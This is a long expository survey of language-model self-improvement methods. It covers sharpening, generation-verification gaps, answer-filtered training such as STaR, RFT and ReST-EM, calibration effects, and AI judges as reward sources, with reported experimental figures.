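Suppose a target is equally likely to be any of 16 entries in a list. Checking entries one at a time gives, on average, 1.31 bits of information about its position after four looks, 2.5 after eight and the full 4 after 15, although the list never changes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) measures information relative to an observer with limited computing time. By that measure, a deterministic calculation can create information. For instance, a pseudorandom generator turns a short seed into a long string that no such observer can predict. That string is only noise, so the new information need not be worth learning.

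Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero, a method in which a model writes its own questions and trains on its most common answer to each, for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked in the fourth round, levelled off, and began to decline in the ninth. The inequality allows the early rise. It also allows the later decline but doesn't require it, because a loop could in principle keep all the information it has.

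### The sharpening account

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, developed the idea of sharpening into a theory of how such gains arise. Sharpening is any process that shifts a model towards responses with a high "self-reward", a score that comes from the model alone. This score can be the probability of the response, the model's own verdict on it, or how often its final answer recurs among other samples. Their proofs use the simplest score, the log-probability of the whole response. Under this score, a perfectly sharpened model would always give the response that was most probable under the original model.

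The original model cannot reliably produce its most probable response, because it picks tokens one at a time. Suppose it starts with token A 60% of the time and then continues in one of ten equally likely ways, so each of these ten responses has a probability of 6%. The other 40% of the time, it starts with token B and always continues in the same way. The response starting with B is the most probable, but a model that always picks the most likely next token will start with A and miss it. Finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method is always efficient, whereas computing the probability of a given response is easy. Training only has to raise the response's probability above one half, because Huang and colleagues proved that picking the most likely token at every step will then find it.

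One way to sharpen a model is to draw several samples per prompt, keep the one with the highest self-reward, and fine-tune on it. Another is reinforcement learning, with the self-reward as the reward and a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the original model $\pi$. If the self-reward is the log-probability, the ideal outcome is a model that gives each response $y$ with a probability proportional to

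$$\pi(y)^{1+1/\beta}$$

In the example with 15 answers, if each answer is a complete response, setting $\beta = 1$ squares the probabilities and raises the right answer's share from 30% to 72%. With $\beta = 1/3$, its share reaches 99%.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on small open models and GPT-3.5, with questions in maths, logic and science. Choosing the most probable of 50 samples beat drawing one sample for every combination of model and task, and often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. Fine-tuning on the chosen samples made some of the gain permanent. Compared with greedy decoding before training, the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini rose by 19% in relative terms on MATH (competition problems), but by only 2% on GSM8K (school word problems). These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers trained only on combinations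 where selection had looked promising and reported the best checkpoint of each run.

Choosing from more samples sometimes made the results worse. One reason was that a weak model's probabilities had little relation to correctness. Another was that shorter responses tend to have higher probabilities, so the selection favoured answers with too little reasoning.

### When checking is better than generating

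A self-reward is useful only if the model is better at recognizing correct answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this advantage as the generation-verification gap. If a model $f$ generates samples and a model $g$ scores them, then

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = \text{acc}(f_g) - \text{acc}(f)$$

where acc is accuracy and $f_g$ is the distribution of $f$'s samples after reweighting by $g$'s scores. For self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. If the checker simply accepts or rejects, the gap on a problem is the rise in the share of correct samples that filtering produces, so it has the same sign as Youden's J. For the earlier model that is right 20% of the time, it is 49 percentage points with the strict checker and 7 with the lenient one.

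Song and colleagues drew 128 samples per problem from each of several Qwen, Llama and Yi models, and had each model judge its own samples. On maths, the smallest models showed no positive gap under nearly every way of asking for a verdict, even though they solved some of the problems. With the more reliable ways of asking, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining. These models are now old, but the measurements are still useful because they separate the quality of the checking from side effects of training. For two of the models, accuracy after one round of training was higher than the gap could explain, because the models had also learned to put their answers in the format the benchmark required.

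Even when checking an answer is easier in theory than generating one, it may not be easier for a given model. A completed Sudoku grid is simple to check, yet on 4 × 4 puzzles the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 had a gap of −0.07 points. The 72-billion-parameter version, which solved 8.8% of the puzzles, had a gap of 17 points. Song and colleagues suspect that pretraining data contains plenty of checked maths but little checked Sudoku.

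The gap also fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds when Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on samples the models themselves had accepted, regardless of model size. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, probably because the models wrongly rejected rare correct answers. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) argues on theoretical grounds that self-correction typically stalls when a model's checking is as noisy as its generation.

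Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics through Solver-Verifier Gap*, fitted curves to this levelling off. They compared the model's uncertainty about its ordinary responses with its uncertainty about the responses it selects as best. In their model, both fall at rates that depend on the difference between them, $\alpha$ for the ordinary responses and $\beta$ for the selected ones. The difference then shrinks exponentially from its initial value $G_0$ to a floor $G_\infty$, and the uncertainty about ordinary responses falls by a total of

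$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\,(G_0 - G_\infty)$$

If the selected responses improve half as fast as the ordinary ones, the ordinary ones improve in total by twice the amount that the gap between them narrows. The curves matched training runs on several models well, but they describe uncertainty rather than correctness, so a model that becomes confidently wrong would count as improving. They also cannot describe a run like R-Zero's, where accuracy rose and then fell.

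### Facts

Factual questions looked like a clear exception in 2024. Song and colleagues found gaps below one percentage point on trivia, even for a model that answered 41% of the questions correctly. They reasoned that a model either has learned a fact or hasn't, and if it hasn't, asking it to check an answer cannot help.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as a cure for an imaginary disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on paraphrases of them. Tests throughout training showed that the models learned to recognize the right answer before they could produce it. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce answers collapsed, while their ability to recognize them declined more slowly and levelled off. The models contained information that direct questions could not retrieve, and sharpening might help in that situation.

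Larger models show the same pattern on facts moderately covered in their training data. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time, for a J of 0.68. If it rejected its own mistakes equally well, filtering would make 87% of its accepted answers correct. It would probably reject fewer of its own mistakes, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores, whereas a model's own mistakes are answers to which it already assigns substantial probability. That difference may also explain part of the disagreement with Song and colleagues, who had models judge their own samples.

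Davidson and colleagues also found that when they trained models on a new answer to an old question, the models switched to producing the new answer but continued to accept the old one as correct. A model that filtered its own data would therefore let outdated answers through.

### Answers the model never gives

Filtering and sharpening multiply the probabilities that a model already assigns. An answer with zero probability stays at zero whatever its weight, and a perfect answer key cannot help if the model never writes the answer down. Very small probabilities cause almost the same problem. Huang and colleagues measure it with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of

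$$\frac{1}{\pi(y^\star \mid x)}$$

where $y^\star$ is the model's most probable response to prompt $x$. A response with a probability of 30% turns up once in 3.3 samples on average, and one with a probability of one in a million turns up once in a million. Huang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any method that can only draw samples and look up their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to this coefficient. The same arithmetic applies to a correct answer that is not the model's favourite.

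A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, because the function that turns its scores into probabilities never returns zero. But common sampling settings drop the least likely tokens, which sets their probability to zero. Even without this cut-off, an answer with a probability of one in a billion has only a 0.1% chance of appearing in a million samples.

This limit applies to a fixed model and a single problem. Training on easier problems could raise the probability of solving harder ones that need the same skills. Song and colleagues allow for this possibility but saw no sign of it in their experiments. Huang and colleagues also proved that deliberately exploring unlikely responses can remove the dependence on coverage. The clearest case is a simplified class of models in which learning about one response also provides information about others.

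### Retraining with an imperfect filter

A filter that contains information the model lacks can add that information to the model, but the filter's errors then enter the model too. Yi and colleagues, whose filtered digit images improved over 40 rounds, analyzed this effect in linear regression, where a model estimates the coefficients that relate inputs to outputs. Sharpening cannot improve a regression model, which has no hidden answers to draw out, so any lasting gain in accuracy has to come from the verifier.

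Suppose a model generates outputs around its current estimate, and a verifier accepts those close enough to its own predictions. If the model's estimate is lower than the verifier's, the verifier rejects more of the low outputs than the high ones, so the average accepted output is higher than the model's estimate. Retraining on the accepted outputs therefore moves the model towards the verifier. If the model acted as its own verifier, it would reject high and low outputs equally, and its estimate would not move on average.

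Suppose a model estimates a number whose true value is 10. The verifier's estimate is 10.5, and each round halves the distance between the two estimates. The table shows the model's error for three starting estimates.

| Starting estimate | Error at start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 3 | 1.75 | 1.13 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
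| 10.2 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.5 |

The model that starts at 13 improves and then levels off. The one that starts at 9 passes close to the truth, then gets worse as it continues toward the verifier's value. The one that starts at 10.2 is already more accurate than its verifier, so training only makes it less accurate.

Yi and colleagues proved the general version. After one round, the model's expected squared error has three parts: random variation in the synthetic data, what remains of the random error in the original estimate, and the error caused by the verifier's bias. More synthetic data shrinks the random variation, and filtering shrinks the original error. One round therefore improves the model if the verifier's bias is small enough and enough samples pass. Over many rounds with growing amounts of data, the estimate converges to the verifier's value, which is correct only if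 the verifier is unbiased. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the final value.

Experiments agreed with the theory. In a 60-round simulation with a biased verifier, the estimate converged to the verifier's value instead of the true one. The digit-image experiment used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real ones; lower scores are better. The best retrained generator scored 21.17, compared with 17.56 for one trained on all 60,000 real digits. When the verifier was trained on fewer real digits, the gains stopped early or reversed.

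This does not contradict Rad and colleagues' result that a noisy verifier with a positive J can still lead to a perfect model. Their theory assumes random errors, whereas a verifier that is off by 0.5 biases the model in the same direction every round.

Even with an unbiased verifier, the result depends on how strictly it filters. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies regression with a verifier that has access to the true value and accepts any output within a fixed tolerance of it. When retraining adjusts all the coefficients, each round shrinks the error inherited from the original model by a constant factor, provided the tolerance is small compared with the random noise in the generated outputs. A tighter tolerance lets fewer samples pass, so it is not always better. When retraining adjusts only some of the coefficients, as in fine-tuning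 methods that save compute, the error can first fall and then rise as the tolerance tightens.

Sheen and Zhou also found that some noise in the generated outputs helps. With too little noise, the outputs stay close to the model's own predictions, and the ones that pass are mostly for inputs where the model was already accurate, so retraining on them corrects little.

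## Keeping only the samples that reach a known answer

Many problem sets come with final answers but no worked solutions. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used the answers to get the solutions from the model itself. The Self-Taught Reasoner needs a pretrained model, problems with known answers and about ten worked examples. It repeats four steps:

1. The model reads the worked examples and a problem, then writes its reasoning and an answer. It picks the most likely token each time, so each problem gets one sample per round.
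2. A program compares the answer with the key and keeps the sample if they match.
3. For each failed problem, the model sees the problem again with the correct answer marked as a hint, and writes reasoning that leads to it. If the sample ends in the marked answer, the program keeps it but removes the hint, so the training text looks as if the model had solved the problem unaided.
4. Fine-tuning the original pretrained model on all the kept samples produces the model for the next round.

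Nobody reads the reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues assumed that reasoning is usually better when it leads to a right answer.

The experiments used GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. One task was to add two numbers of up to five digits, writing out the working digit by digit. At first, GPT-J solved fewer than 1% of two-digit sums, but one round with hints raised this to 32%. After 16 rounds, its accuracy over all lengths was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a GPT-J fine-tuned on 10,000 sums without working. Without hints, it made little progress on sums of each length until it had mastered the shorter ones.

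The other tasks were CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, and GSM8K.

| GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, this almost matched the 73.0% that a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is 30 times larger, scored. The GSM8K scores are only of historical interest, since small open models now solve more than 85% of those problems.

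### Drawing many samples per problem

Later versions mostly dropped the hints and drew more samples instead. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a model first learns from human solutions and then draws 100 samples for each training question. A program removes samples with a wrong answer or a miscalculation. It keeps one sample for each distinct list of equations, and the pretrained model then trains on these together with the human solutions. On GSM8K, the benefit depended on how varied the accepted samples were:

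| Model | Human solutions only | With accepted samples | Correct samples per question | Distinct ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The largest model solved the training questions most often but nearly always in the same way, so it could learn little from its own samples. Keeping the duplicates did not help either. When Yuan and colleagues pooled accepted samples from several models, LLaMA-7B reached 49.3%, though part of that gain came from larger models' samples and is not self-improvement.

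Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, repeated the cycle over several rounds and needed no human solutions. Their method, ReST-EM, draws 32 samples per maths problem or 64 per programming problem, and keeps at most ten correct ones so that easy problems don't dominate. Like STaR, it restarts from the original model each round. With Google's PaLM 2 models, accuracy on MATH rose by 5.94 percentage points for the small version and 6.34 for the large one. The large model reached 41.9% in the third round, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples.

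The number of useful rounds is limited. On APPS, a programming dataset with 2,342 training problems, training accuracy kept rising in the second round while test accuracy fell. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since each round reuses the same small set of problems.

A fairer test of the samples themselves used about 5,000 MATH questions with one solution each. Training on the model's own solutions worked better than training on the human ones, possibly because the model's solutions are closer to what it would already write. Pass@k also rose for every k tested, unlike in Song and colleagues' self-judged training, perhaps because checking against an answer key doesn't filter out correct solutions for being unusual.

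Filtering by a known answer is now one stage in longer pipelines, such as R1's. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) treats STaR and RFT as two names for the same method, and reports that the developers of the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 used this method to expand their fine-tuning data. Often a stronger model writes the samples. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes a typical setup in which a teacher such as GPT-4 answers each question several times and a program discards the wrong answers. The student model then learns from the teacher's knowledge as well as from the answer key.

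### What the key checks and what the model learns

Filtering against an answer key checks only the final answer, but fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in an accepted sample, including the reasoning. If a question has k equally likely answers, the key provides at most log₂ k bits of information about which one is correct. That is 1 bit for a yes-or-no question and 2.3 bits for a question with five options, while the reasoning may be hundreds of tokens long.

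As a test of reasoning, the key's quality depends on how easy the answer is to guess. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 30% of its samples and then always gets the right answer, and on the other 70% it guesses among k options. The share of sound reasoning among the accepted samples is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7/k}$$

In the terms used for checkers, the true-positive rate for sound reasoning is 100% and the false-positive rate is 1/k.

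| Kind of answer | k | Youden's J for reasoning | Sound among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 0.5 | 46% |
| Five options | 5 | 0.8 | 68% |
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 99.8% |

So with yes-or-no questions, more than half of the training text would be reasoning unrelated to the answer. Guesses are often better than random. Zelikman and colleagues note that on CommonsenseQA, simple tricks such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question are right about 30% of the time. At that rate, the share of sound reasoning would fall from 68% to 59%.

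Filtering on numerical answers is safer, but it can still keep samples with faulty reasoning, because faulty reasoning about a maths problem seldom ends in a random number. Koh and colleagues give the example of a mailman who has 24 pieces of junk mail for each block, with six houses on a block. One sample misread this as six blocks, but still divided 24 by 6 and got the right answer of four pieces per house.

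The filter also does nothing to separate good reasoning from bad once both have reached the right answer. Singh and colleagues derive the ideal result of one round as

$$q(y \mid x) \propto r(x,y)\,\pi(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi$ is the current model, $x$ the problem, $y$ a sample, and $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. All accepted samples keep their relative probabilities. If lucky guesses are twice as common as sound solutions among them, they will still be twice as common after training.

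The effect of repeated rounds depends on whether the model has memorized the answers. On problems it has not seen, bad reasoning reaches the right answer only by chance, so each round multiplies the odds of sound reasoning by k. With yes-or-no questions, the share of sound reasoning would rise from 30% to 46%, then 63%, then 77%. But if the same problems come back and the model remembers their answers, samples with bad reasoning pass every time and the share stays at 46%. New problems in each round therefore help more than new samples for old problems.

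There is some direct evidence that answer filtering can improve reasoning. In a small study, Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations for 50 CommonsenseQA questions that GPT-J answered correctly both before and after training. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanation above the untrained model's, but persuasive explanations need not be sound. The trained model also produced some very poor explanations. For example, it explained that a dog would bark up a tree because squirrels are not small dogs.

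### Filters that look at the reasoning

In *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*, Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tested how much unsound reasoning matters by removing it and training again. They used logic problems from the PrOntoQA dataset, each of which lists some facts and rules, such as "every wumpus is feisty", and asks whether a statement is true or false. Their tool, LogicGuide, has the model translate the facts and rules into a formal language. Whenever the model is about to draw a conclusion, a theorem-proving program lists the conclusions that validly follow, and the model must choose one of them.

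Poesia and colleagues ran two rounds of STaR on LLaMA 13B with 200 problems and compared three ways of selecting samples. Training on all samples that reached the right answer without LogicGuide brought no meaningful gain. When the samples were written with LogicGuide, accuracy on new problems rose from 72% to 80% after one round. Some of these samples still reached the right answer by a lucky guess, after a few valid deductions and an unfinished proof. Keeping only samples whose final answer LogicGuide had certified raised accuracy to as much as 86%. The gap between 80% and 86% is the clearest evidence about filtering, since both versions used LogicGuide and only the selection differed.

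Plain filtering fails, even though the guessing example predicts that one round on yes-or-no questions would raise accuracy on new problems from 65% to 73%. A likely reason for the difference is that the example assumes a model learns sound and unsound reasoning equally well, whereas a guess presented as an argument is probably much easier to imitate than a valid deduction.

Plain filtering did help in another of their experiments. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 correct solutions to longer logic problems and tested it, without LogicGuide, on ReClor, a set of four-option questions from graduate admission exams. The score rose from 52.5% to 58.3% after training on solutions written without LogicGuide, and to 65% after training on solutions written with it.

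The method can also work on two-option questions. Koh and colleagues used STaR to train Llama 3.2 3B on CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. The model scored 53.4% when each round restarted from the original model, and 94.2% when each round continued from the last. Both scores come from a single random seed. They measure only final answers, so the model may have found a shortcut. Across all their experiments, continuing from the last model raised average accuracy from 73.6% to 79.0%. Singh and colleagues had found that restarting made little difference on the training task but preserved more of the model's ability on a related one.

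Formal certification works only where a problem can be translated into logic. *Self-Training Meets Consistency* (Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak, 2024) proposed a less demanding filter for multiple-choice questions. The model draws 16 samples per question. Before it is trained on any of them, it reads the reasoning in each sample and judges each option separately as correct or incorrect. Reasoning that supports the right answer should also help a reader reject the wrong ones, so the filter discards samples that lead to too many misjudged options. The correct verdicts all follow from the original answer key, so the filter adds no outside information about the answers, but it uses the key to test more of the text.

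| Llama 3 8B trained on | ReClor | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All samples with the right answer (RFT) | 64.4% | 80.7% | 78.5% |
| Samples that also pass the consistency filter | 66.1% | 81.4% | 79.4% |
| The same, followed by DPO on preferred reasoning | 69.5% | 81.9% | 81.4% |
| Answer labels alone, no reasoning | 77.4% | 80.8% | 80.2% |

The filter improved all three scores while reducing the amount of training data, but the gains were small. On ReClor, the model did much better when it learned to name the answer without any reasoning, as the last row shows. Lee and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the reasoning on ReClor. The grade for logical robustness rose from 2.66 with RFT to 2.92 with the filter, so the reasoning may have improved more than the accuracy suggests.

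### Hints: explanation or rationalisation?

Zelikman and colleagues aptly named their hint step "rationalization". In an ordinary sample, unsound reasoning reaches the right answer only with some luck, but in a hinted sample the model has already read the answer and can copy it. The false-positive rate for unsound reasoning therefore approaches 100%, and J approaches zero. This is the same as k = 1 in the guessing example, where filtering leaves the share of sound reasoning at 30%.

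A sample can reach the known answer through reasoning that doesn't support it. In one example, a man buys coffee while waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and the question is where he might be. The answer key gives "train station". The model argued that an airport is a place where people wait for flights, and then concluded that the answer was the train station. This happened in runs where some of the training examples contained hints, and the model had learned that the hinted answer was always right.

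There is still a reasonable case for hints. People often understand a solution only after seeing where it leads, and how a derivation was found doesn't affect whether it is valid. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) makes this idea precise by treating the reasoning as a hidden variable $z$ between the question $x$ and the answer $y$. The ideal training text then comes from $p(z \mid x, y)$, the reasoning the model would have written when it reached the right answer by itself. Hinted samples are an attempt to get such text with little compute. But a model that sees the answer may write things it would never have written without it, so the hinted distribution can be quite different from the ideal one.

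How much this matters depends on the task. Hints worked well on addition problems, where the steps are largely fixed and a mistake in one usually leads to a wrong total. They raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 3.7 percentage points. On GSM8K they supplied only 0.5% of the training data and made little difference. In later work on maths, Singh and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that hints substantially increased the number of solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning, and Koh and colleagues stopped using hints on their maths datasets because they lowered accuracy.

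The alternative, drawing more varied samples, had looked worse in 2022. When Zelikman and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that makes token choices more random, GPT-J reached more right answers through wrong reasoning, and its working degenerated into nonsense. RFT and ReST-EM succeeded at a temperature of 0.7, which had failed for GPT-J. Their models were stronger, and RFT also checked the calculations.

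### What happens to the model's confidence

A model trained only on accepted samples never sees an example of a wrong solution marked as wrong. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, argue that this makes models overconfident. To measure confidence, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They then sorted the answers into groups $B_m$ by confidence and computed the expected calibration error,

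$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, and acc and conf are a group's accuracy and average confidence. If a model is 90% confident in all its answers and gets 60% of them right, the error is 0.3.

The table shows results on MATH after three rounds. EpiCaR, the paper's method, trains the model to solve problems and to judge its own solutions, answering "yes" to right ones and "no" to wrong ones.

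| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after STaR | ECE before | ECE after STaR | ECE after EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4% | 38.2% | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7% | 43.2% | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9% | 49.5% | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3% | 3.5% | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6% | 7.4% | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3% | 13.5% | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |

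Only Qwen-3-4B shows a large increase in calibration error in Yeom and colleagues' figures, which don't support their claim that STaR consistently worsens calibration. The Llama models hardly changed in accuracy either, so their results are weak evidence of how successful training affects confidence.

Even the Qwen-3-4B result reverses on GSM8K, where the model solves about 86% of problems and STaR reduced its calibration error from 0.364 to 0.099. Both results would make sense if training had made the model more confident about everything, since that would worsen calibration on problems it often gets wrong and improve it on problems it usually gets right. On MATH, the model also became better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Answer filtering can therefore worsen calibration, but it doesn't do so consistently.

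Compared with STaR, the remedy reduced the error for the four larger models in the table and increased it for the two smallest. Its "yes" and "no" labels come from the same answer key, but they keep the information about wrong samples that STaR discards. Better confidence estimates can also reduce the number of samples needed for a vote. When Yeom and colleagues weighted each sample's vote by the model's confidence, their 8-billion-parameter model needed ten samples to match the accuracy that STaR reached with 30.

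### Problems the model rarely or never solves

Filtering by answers teaches a model most about problems it can already solve. If the model solves a problem with probability $P$, the gradient of its expected reward, which is the direction in which training moves the model, is

$$\nabla P = P \cdot \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ is correct}\bigr]$$

so a problem with a 90% success rate carries nine times the weight of one with a 10% rate. Phan and colleagues maximize $\log P$ instead, which removes the factor $P$ and gives both problems equal weight. In practice, they store one correct sample for each problem and replace it whenever the model finds another, so that a problem it solves only occasionally still contributes to every pass. This typically improved accuracy more than STaR did on GSM8K and on a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

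Koh and colleagues counted how often each problem in a set of science questions entered STaR's training data over ten rounds. The hardest problems entered once or twice and the easiest 10 to 13 times. Across six datasets, 91% of the problems in the quarter trained on most often were still in that quarter three rounds later.

Simply favouring hard problems lets through more flawed reasoning, because a right answer to a hard problem is more likely to be lucky. When Koh and colleagues did this, GPT-4o flagged flawed reasoning in 9% more of the accepted samples on average. Their method, AdaSTaR, therefore mixes in easier problems while the model is weak and phases them out as it improves. It had the best or joint best accuracy on all six datasets, and accuracy fell on every one when the easier problems were left out.

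Reweighting cannot help with a problem that the model never solves, so Phan and colleagues leave such problems out of the calculation until they get a correct sample. A model that is too weak may never start improving. GPT-2 could not learn even addition with STaR, and none of the variants that Koh and colleagues tested improved Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, although they worked with Qwen 2.5 3B. STaR can use problems that the model never solves only by giving it the answer as a hint, and then a match with the answer key no longer tests the reasoning. Many developers therefore start from a model already trained on worked solutions or instructions.

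## Rewards from another AI model acting as judge

STaR needs an answer key, but most requests to a language model, such as those for a summary, a cover letter or advice about a sore knee, don't have one. Even in maths, a simple rule may fail to recognize a right answer in an unusual form. Developers therefore often have a second language model grade each sample. The true-positive rate T, the false-positive rate F and J describe this judge as they do any other checker.

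### From preference labels to direct scores

AI judges entered training as a replacement for people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns from their choices. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and training fits the scores to the Bradley–Terry formula

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\bigr)$$

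where $\sigma$ is the same function as in DPO. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that people prefer the first answer, and a lead of one point means 73%. The finished reward model can score any number of new samples, and reinforcement learning then pushes the main model towards high scores.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps these steps but has a language model make the comparisons. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in 2022 as part of Constitutional AI, in which a model follows a written list of principles, the "constitution", when it generates and selects answers. According to the summary in *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024), the method needed no human labels for harmlessness and matched or beat training on human feedback on that measure. Models also got better at identifying harmful answers as they grew more capable, especially if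 they reasoned step by step first. In 2023, another team found strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another.

In the second form of judging, the judge reads each sample during training and its score or verdict is the reward, with no separate reward model. According to Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *CAMEL*, a reward model that outputs a single number is fast, while a judge that writes out its reasoning uses more computing power but often does better on difficult comparisons. Their 14-billion-parameter judge can give a verdict alone or reason first. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs, it picked the better answer 74.8% of the time with a verdict alone and 84.2% when it reasoned first. On JudgeBench, reasoning raised its accuracy from 65.2% to 71.6%, and all but one of the models they compared scored lower.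 Guessing would give 50%.

An AI model that hasn't been trained to judge is usually less accurate than a trained reward model on the kind of data the reward model was trained on. Mahan and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B choose between answers from a large preference dataset. It agreed with the dataset's labels 52% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first, whereas reward models trained on the same kind of data reached 73% to 74%. They then trained the judge with STaR, treating the labels as correct. Fine-tuning on reasoning that led to correct verdicts did not improve agreement, but DPO, which also learns from reasoning that led to wrong verdicts, raised it to 73.9%.

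Direct scores have a further weakness, which Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measured by asking the same judge to rate answers from 1 to 5 and also to compare them in pairs. With Llama 3.1 70B as judge, the two methods conflicted on 23.3% of pairs: the answer with the lower rating won, for example, or two answers with equal ratings did not tie. Much of this comes from the coarse scale, which gives the same rating to answers of different quality. In GRPO, a group of samples with identical ratings teaches the model nothing. A remedy is to average over the judge's probabilities for each possible rating:

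$$S = \sum_s s\,p(s)$$

If the judge gives one answer a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5, and gives another answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, the most likely rating is 4 for both, but the average ratings are 4.1 and 4.4. Using the average together with a finer scale reduced the conflicts to 14.9%.

### What a judge can add from outside

An AI judge can add new information about correctness only if it has access to something the trained model lacks, such as a reference answer, written principles or a rubric, the knowledge of a different model, or the results of tools. A frozen copy of the trained model, given nothing else to read, adds no new information about correctness.

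A reference answer helps most on questions with a single right answer. *VerifyBench* (2025) contains 1,000 questions in maths, logic and general reasoning, each with one correct and one wrong output that people have labelled. Since half the outputs are correct, a judge's J is twice its accuracy minus one.

| Judge | Accuracy with reference | Accuracy without | J with reference | J without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
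| Qwen3-235B | 93.8% | 80.2% | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 75.0% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 74.4% | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% | 0.62 | 0.24 |

The 4-billion-parameter judge with the reference was more accurate than the 235-billion-parameter judge without it. With a reference, the judge only has to check whether two answers mean the same thing. The information about correctness comes from the answer key, as it does in STaR, and the judge replaces the program that compares strings. Its remaining errors are also errors in comparing answers. Judges often reject a correct list of values, for example, because the order differs from the reference.

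When a task has many acceptable answers, a judge needs the source material. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked an assistant what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant had retrieved three passages, one of which gave a price range, but it answered that they did not settle the question. A judge given only this cautious, fluent answer found no error in three attempts, but it caught the mistake when it was also given the passages.

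The same pattern held for three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On a benchmark of claims that should follow from a source text, their J was between 0.13 and 0.17 without the source and between 0.55 and 0.59 with it. The cheapest judge with the source did far better than the most expensive one without it. On news summaries, a judge given only a correct reference summary did no better than one given neither the reference nor the source article. Adding the reference to the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article alone, probably because a good summary can differ from the reference in many ways that are not errors.

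Feedback from a judge that lacks this material can be worse than none. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers to instructions that contained checkable constraints, such as a word limit. Its original answers met 84% of the constraints. This fell to 70% when the model revised using reports from a judge that had not seen the instructions, but rose to 87% when it was told only to revise, and to 90% when it received an accurate list of the constraints it had missed. The experiment tested revision, not training, but rewards from such a judge would also push a model toward missing constraints.

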